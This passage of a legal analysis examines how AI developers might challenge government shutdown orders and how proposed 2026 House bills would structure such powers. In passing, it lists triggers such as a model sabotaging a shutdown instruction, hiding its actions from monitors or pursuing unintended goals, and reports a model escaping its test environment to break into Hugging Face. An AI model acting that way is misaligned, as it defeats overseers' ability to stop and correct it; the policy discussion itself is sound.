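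Many developers would have no treaty to use. The Energy Charter Treaty covers only energy. The United States has investment treaties with some EU members, mostly in central and eastern Europe, but not with Germany, France or the EU itself. A developer that serves Polish customers from a data centre in Virginia would also struggle to show that it has an investment in Poland.

European companies have largely lost the ability to use investment treaty arbitration against EU governments. The Court of Justice held in *Slovak Republic v. Achmea* (2018) that arbitration under a treaty between two EU members was incompatible with EU law. The tribunal in *Vattenfall AB and others v. Federal Republic of Germany* refused to dismiss its case on that ground, but national courts have been less willing to let such claims proceed. Mealey's (2024), in *Investors’ $1.4B Euro ICSID Claim Ended After German Court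 Bars Intra-EU Claims*, reported that two coal investors gave up a €1.4 billion claim over a ban on coal-fired power after Germany's highest court declared the claim impermissible.

A company that restructures to gain treaty protection once a dispute is foreseeable risks having its claim dismissed. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when Australia was planning to require plain cigarette packets, then sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In 2015 the arbitrators dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights because the dispute was foreseeable when the company restructured. An AI developer that reorganised now to gain protection from a shutdown would run the same risk.

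Shareholders may do better under a treaty than in an American court, where the claim normally belongs to the developer. Many treaties protect shares as investments in their own right. A South Korean shareholder in an American developer could try to sue the United States under its trade agreement with South Korea, although the United States would dispute the shareholder's right to claim for the company's losses. The agreement also has an exception for essential security, and under a footnote, arbitrators must find that the exception applies if a government invokes it.

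### The police-power defence

Governments can defend a shutdown under international law by arguing that it was ordinary regulation to protect the public. The best-known statement of this defence comes from *Methanex v. United States* (2005). California had banned MTBE, a petrol additive that was contaminating drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made an ingredient of MTBE, claimed about $970 million. It lost and had to pay roughly $4 million in costs.

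The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory regulation, made for a public purpose and with due process, is not an expropriation that requires payment. It made an exception for a government that had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. California had commissioned a university study and held public hearings before it acted, which made its ban easy to defend.

The tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) applied similar reasoning to cigarette rules. Uruguay required health warnings covering 80% of each packet and allowed only one version of each brand, so Philip Morris had to withdraw seven of its twelve products. The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because the company still had a profitable business and because Uruguay had validly used its police power to protect public health. One arbitrator dissented on another claim because he thought the one-version rule was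 arbitrary.

Other tribunals have looked more closely at whether the danger justified the loss. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), officials refused to renew a Spanish company's permit for a hazardous-waste site. The tribunal found that they were responding mainly to local protests and not to a real threat to health, and awarded the company about $5.5 million. It gave public fear much less weight than Germany's Constitutional Court later did.

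A general law that suspended every model with a proven, dangerous ability would fit *Methanex* well, especially if developers had a hearing first. A letter that gave no facts and targeted one company would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show that it had acted fairly and with good reason for leaving similar models online. If the company had also lost its weights, arbitrators who followed *Tecmed* would ask why a suspension was not enough.

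## Drafting a shutdown power that can withstand these claims

Congress has never passed a statute for shutting down AI models, so the Commerce Department had to use export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Two bills introduced in the U.S. House that July, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would each create a shutdown power. Either would make it much harder for a developer to argue that the official who ordered a shutdown had no authority. But the Kill Switch Act guarantees the developer almost no hearing, and the FRONTIER Act keeps most challenges out of court for up to 45 days.

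### What the two bills would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns and would require the largest developers to maintain the technical means to carry them out.

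Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) the same day. It would regulate frontier developers more generally, through audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. By early September, the only action listed for the FRONTIER Act in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) was its referral to two committees. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session in September and new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, thought the chance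 to act before the November elections had essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy was preparing a kill-switch bill, with no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Lieu's office published the Kill Switch Act in a version dated July 13, and Trahan's office published the FRONTIER Act in one dated July 22. Their terms compare as follows:

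| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident has happened | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Evidence | The Secretary's determination, later reported to Congress | A preliminary basis at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons |
| Notice and chance to cure | Not required | Required unless the danger is too urgent |
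| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | On the Secretary, at the agency's hearing |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order |
| Penalties for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| Weights | The developer must preserve them | No rule |
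| Compensation | No clause | No clause |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could act only after a model had, outside structured testing, sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction, hidden what it was doing from a monitoring system, pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. A judge can check whether these events happened. But the Secretary could not act on a test showing that a model was about to cause a disaster.

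The bill probably would not have covered the Anthropic episode, although Lieu's office presents it as a response to that episode, because Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 and the model did what they asked. The bill fits OpenAI's Hugging Face incident better. OpenAI might argue that its model was still being tested when it broke into Hugging Face, but the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the model had escaped its test environment.

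The bill may also exempt some makers of new models. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a single model, the maker of a model released this year could claim to be exempt because that model earned nothing last year. Reading the term to mean a product line such as ChatGPT would avoid this problem. The Secretary has to update these definitions by rule and could settle the point, but it would be safer for Congress to do so.

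The FRONTIER Act's trigger is instead a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must be helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This would let officials prevent a disaster, but the word "imminent" does little to restrain them. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and any risk that exists today is present, even if the harm is years away. A better definition would require that the *harm* could happen before ordinary regulation could prevent it.

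Under this definition, it is unclear whether a developer would benefit from comparing its model with rivals' models. The FRONTIER Act excludes information only if people can already find it somewhere other than in another AI model, so Anthropic's finding that GPT-5.5 could do the same things would not satisfy that exclusion. But another clause covers only weapons assistance that the public cannot get, and Anthropic could still argue that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available."

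### The Kill Switch timetable

A developer that received a Kill Switch order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, so a developer that used its full 48 hours could wait until day 7 for an answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would be considered denied.

A week is quick by the standard of *Barry v. Barchi*, the racehorse trainer's case. But nobody has to hold a hearing, show the developer any evidence or read its petition. Under the *Mathews* balance, a court could well find the process inadequate, because a wrongful shutdown is costly and a written reply takes little effort. A developer that ignored the order until day 7 could face penalties of up to $140 million.

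The bill lets the developer petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order without first asking for reconsideration. The bill gives the judges no deadline, and the order has no expiry date. Anthropic's expedited challenge to its supply-chain label in the same court took 200 days from filing to judgment. At that pace, a developer that sued on day 7 would get its ruling on day 207, and the order would stay in force until then unless the judges suspended it. The department's determination might also come with no explanation, in which case the judges might send it back and ask for one.

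### The FRONTIER timetable

The Commerce Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. If the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary also uses all the time available, the order runs like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
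| 10 | Last day to apply for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless renewed |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by applying sooner. The order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision or on day 45, whichever comes first, so an application on day 1 and a decision on day 20 would end it on day 27 unless a final order had followed. Delay also hurts the government, because the Secretary can't issue a final order without deciding a timely application, and the provisional order still can't run past day 45.

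At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase. In federal contracting rules, where it is the standard for suspending a contractor, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is well below "more likely than not". The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer. But the developer may see all the information the Secretary relied on, with no exception for classified information, whereas *Ralls* required disclosure of only the unclassified evidence. Unless the drafters want Commerce to build its cases on evidence it can share, they will need to add a procedure for lawyers with security clearance.

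Ordinary court review has to wait for a final order, because under the bill a provisional order is not final agency action and courts cannot review or suspend one before then. In the timetable above, a developer could first sue over the order between day 40 and day 45. The district court would then have to set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible, but it would have no deadline for its judgment. It could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes review in the Washington courts but does not mention that it must wait for a final order.

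Congress has considerable freedom to design review this way. The National Law Review draws that lesson for businesses from *Mullins*, a recent immigration ruling in which a statute displaced the usual route to review under the Administrative Procedure Act. But the FRONTIER Act leaves a gap that its sponsors may not have intended. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer never gets ordinary review of a shutdown that could have lasted up to 45 days. It would probably get no compensation either. If a model sells evenly over an 18-month commercial life, 45 days accounts for about 8% of its sales.

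### Constitutional complaints about one order

The FRONTIER Act has an exception that lets courts hear, at any time, a claim that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act", violates the Constitution. A challenge to the whole of section 8 clearly qualifies. The wording resembles that of *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let companies challenge an agency's structure in court without first going through the agency's own proceedings.

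Suppose instead that a developer wants to argue on day 2 that Commerce had no good reason to skip notice, or that the order punishes the developer for criticising the president. The developer accepts that section 8 is valid but objects to how the Secretary used it, so its challenge fits the exception badly. In *Johnson v. Robison* (1974), the Supreme Court made a similar distinction between challenging a veterans' benefits law and challenging an official's decision under that law.

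The developer could reply that section 8 violates the Constitution as applied to its own model. It could also cite *Webster v. Doe*, which requires Congress to speak clearly if it wants to bar constitutional claims. The government would answer that the bill only postpones the claim, and that *Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich* (1994) allows Congress to send a company through an agency's procedure first if a court can hear the claim later. That is a good answer when a final order follows, but it fails when the provisional order lapses on its own, because then there is no later proceeding. A judge would then have strong reasons to read the exception generously, but the text could easily support a refusal. Adding "or an order issued under it" would remove the doubt.

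The penalties make the gap more serious. Someone who wilfully disobeys an emergency order can go to prison, and the FRONTIER Act bars anyone from contesting a final order's validity in an enforcement case. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a similar bar for people prosecuted under wartime price controls because they could have challenged the rules earlier in a special court. A developer under a provisional order has had no such chance. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court let defendants contest old deportation orders at their criminal trial because they had been denied judicial review of them.

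One remedy would be to let the district court hear an urgent motion within, say, five days of a provisional order, and suspend the order only if the government had no reasonable basis for it. The judge would only need to catch the worst mistakes, though officials would object that the judge would be ruling on a technical danger before the agency had finished examining it. *Designing Legible Emergency Powers* (2026) reports an argument by Samer Saffarini that closer review of financial regulators would discourage them from raising false alarms. But officials who fear losing in court might wait too long in a real emergency. If judges treated a model's answers as speech, even a quick motion might fall short of the *Freedman* safeguards, which put the burden on the government in court.

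### Graduated measures

A statute can require officials to use the mildest measure that works. Before cutting everyone off, they might slow a model down, disable one ability, block certain users or switch customers to an older version. A narrow order is easier to defend against a speech claim and causes smaller losses. It also avoids the government's problem in the wind cases, where judges asked why it had stopped work that did not cause the danger.

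The Kill Switch Act requires any order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The FRONTIER Act allows partial orders but does not expressly require them. It has a similar effect, however, because the Secretary must rescind any part of an order that is not needed to prevent the risk.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that a shutdown could disrupt businesses that depend on a model. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider backup systems and critical infrastructure, but only when writing the general rules on shutdown capability. A drafter could easily extend that duty to individual orders, so that a hospital, for example, would not lose a system overnight because the model mishandled hacking requests.

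Graduated measures can fail. If officials block one jailbreak, users may move to another by the next day, and a developer can litigate whether each step was necessary. A gradual slowdown is also poorly suited to a model that is evading its developer's control. The statute should therefore let officials start with a full suspension if they explain why milder measures would not work.

Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, a FRONTIER order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. This stops a developer from evading the order by renaming its files. But it also keeps a repaired version offline until the Secretary rescinds the order, and the developer's next model may be covered if the suspended one generated much of its training data. The Secretary has 14 days to answer an application for rescission. A shorter deadline would be reasonable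 for a simple repair that outside testers have already confirmed.

### Keeping the weights

The Kill Switch Act requires a developer to preserve the model's weights and operating records after any order. The bill's list of possible measures is open-ended, but an official could hardly order deletion when the bill requires preservation.

The FRONTIER Act does not explicitly forbid orders to delete a model, but its wording suggests that the Secretary could not issue one. The Secretary may suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions *storing* a model, so the drafters knew how to refer to storage and left it out of that power. Deletion is also hard to reconcile with orders that expire. Still, an explicit ban on deletion orders would be better than relying on an inference, and the developer should not be free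 to delete the evidence either.

Preserving the model allows a mistaken shutdown to be reversed and lets investigators study the fault. It also avoids most of the property claims. But somebody could steal the stored copy, and if the model can design a pathogen, a stolen copy could be more dangerous than a supervised public service. For such models, Congress could allow deletion after a full hearing, with a judge's approval, if the government proves that no available storage is safe enough.

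### Written reasons

Every FRONTIER order must identify the model, describe the acts or circumstances that create the risk, and state what would end the order. A final order must also include the facts and principal reasons. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must describe how. Lutnick's June letter would not have met most of these requirements.

With written reasons, the developer learns what to answer or repair, and the government has a record that a court can rely on to uphold the order. Salazar lacked such a record when he first stopped deepwater drilling. But writing reasons takes time, and a detailed description of a jailbreak would help anyone who wanted to use it. The FRONTIER Act deals with the disclosure risk sensibly by publishing only final orders and allowing redactions.

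Its rule on technical evidence is less sensible. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department has already published methods for doing so. Section 8 sets no deadline for publishing them, so the Secretary could avoid assessments indefinitely by never publishing any. A deadline of, say, 180 days would fix this. The methods would go out of date quickly, so the Secretary would also need permission to depart from them with an explanation.

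### Automatic expiry

An order that expires automatically makes officials reassess the danger before they can extend it, which matters for AI because a developer may repair a fault in weeks. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to justify continuing an order with a new finding based on the facts at the time, whereas under the Kill Switch Act the developer has to persuade someone to end it.

Expiry dates offer less protection than they seem to if officials can renew orders without limit. The Energy Department used a 90-day order to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned closure in May 2025, then renewed the order in August and November. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump’s Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) found that orders of this kind depart from historical practice and have a doubtful legal basis. An article in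 Lawfare argues more generally that judges may need to examine emergency claims more closely, because President Trump has used emergency powers as a routine policy tool, more often than any other recent president.

The FRONTIER Act does not cap renewals. If a final order were issued on day 45, the first renewal would run to day 225 and the second to day 315. A model with an 18-month life and even sales would have lost half its selling time by day 274, during the second renewal. A takings claim starts to become realistic at about that point. Congress could require a judge's approval for a second renewal.

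A shutdown order should have an end date, even though the model may still be dangerous when the order expires. If the model can still help someone build a weapon on day 135, an overworked department that misses a renewal deadline would put it back online. That risk is a reason to allow a short extension while a renewal is pending.

### One exclusive procedure

Officials who dislike a new statute's safeguards may use an older one that has none. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action that bypasses section 8 is unenforceable, and the developer can sue over it. A president who ignored that rule would be acting against the will of Congress, as Truman was in the steel case.

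The clause even applies to informal pressure, because it covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. A request like the one that led OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 might qualify, though a developer that agreed to such a request is unlikely to sue over it.

The weak point is that exclusivity depends on the stated reason for the action. Lutnick's letter rested on a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. If he sent it again, he could cite espionage rather than catastrophe. An official who alleges a disaster would have to follow section 8, but one who alleges a smaller danger could use export controls, which face much weaker court review. A judge might look behind the stated reason, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* when it found the department's explanation for a census question contrived, but that requires unusually good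 evidence.

A broader clause could cover every federal order that takes a model away from American users, whatever the reason. It would need exceptions for sanctions, criminal investigations and actual exports, such as shipping weights to China. Each exception would give officials another way around the safeguards, but leaving one out could block a legitimate response that nobody had foreseen. The broader clause with a short list of exceptions still seems better, because Congress can add an exception later more easily than a developer can make up a year lost to a shutdown.

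Congress would also have to reconcile the two bills if it passed both. The FRONTIER Act overrides any power that does not expressly refer to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. A Homeland Security order based on a continuing catastrophic danger would then be unenforceable, although one that responded only to a past incident might still be enforceable.

### Paying as part of the scheme

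Neither the Kill Switch Act nor section 8 of the FRONTIER Act provides for compensation, but that does not bar a claim. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that owners could sue under the Tucker Act because the pesticide statute had not clearly withdrawn that right. A developer would still face all the obstacles of an ordinary takings case, and most claims over suspensions would fail.

The pesticide statute contains a better model for settling compensation. A company that wants to rely on a rival's safety data has to offer to pay for it. If they can't agree on an amount, an arbitrator decides, and courts can overturn the award only for fraud, misrepresentation or similar misconduct. A data owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the data owner had to try arbitration first and could then sue the government for any shortfall.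 In *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), the Court upheld this arbitration system despite the limited court review.

Arbitrators who understood AI could value a deleted model sooner than a general court, while the people who ran it still remembered how well it worked. They would need a formula, however. The pesticide law never supplied one, so companies fought over whether to pay a share of the testing costs or a share of the profits. A pesticide maker pays for data that it gets to use, but nobody gains the use of a deleted model, so the money would have to come from taxpayers or from a levy on frontier developers. A levy makes some sense because the suspended company's customers are likely to move to its rivals.

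Livestock law is a closer analogy to a shutdown order. The Animal Health Protection Act of 2002 generally requires the Agriculture Department to pay market value for animals it destroys to control disease. American farmers therefore know the rule in advance, whereas Denmark's government agreed on payment for its mink farmers only after the cull. Compensation is partly meant to encourage farmers to report disease. The department does not pay for birds that die of avian influenza before officials destroy the flock, so a farmer who hides an outbreak receives less as more birds die.

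AI developers have the same reason to stay quiet. The Kill Switch Act requires them to report an incident within 15 days, but the report gives the Secretary grounds for a shutdown. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown would cost a developer $100 million. If the developer hides the fault, there is a 30% chance that officials will find out, shut the model down and add a $50 million penalty. Hiding the fault would then cost $45 million on average, compared with $100 million for reporting it. If the government paid 60% of a reporting developer's loss, reporting would cost $40 million.

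Compensation could reward carelessness. Suppose that $10 million of extra testing before release would reduce the chance of such a fault by 30 percentage points. With 60% compensation, the testing saves the developer $12 million on average, so it is still worth doing. With full compensation, it saves nothing. Partial compensation can therefore encourage reporting while preserving the reason to be careful, but only if Congress gets the percentage roughly right, and it will not have good figures for setting it.

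Higher penalties could achieve the same thing at no cost to the public. In the example, a penalty of $250 million would raise the expected cost of hiding the fault to $105 million, and the developer would report without being paid. But if the chance of discovery were only 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $1.9 billion. Payment makes the most sense for faults that only the developer is likely to find.

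Congress could also attach conditions to compensation. By December 2024 avian influenza had struck dozens of commercial poultry farms more than once, and the Agriculture Department began requiring previously infected farms to pass a biosecurity audit before restocking to qualify for future payments. An AI statute could similarly limit compensation to developers that had passed an independent audit and reported the fault on time. It could provide full compensation when the government's test turned out to be wrong, since the developer's carelessness would not have caused that loss.

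A payment clause could solve two problems the courts have created. It could provide for compensation even if a judge later found the order unlawful, so a developer would not have to choose between getting its model back and being paid. It could also exempt these claims from 28 U.S.C. § 1500, so the developer could challenge the order and seek payment at the same time.
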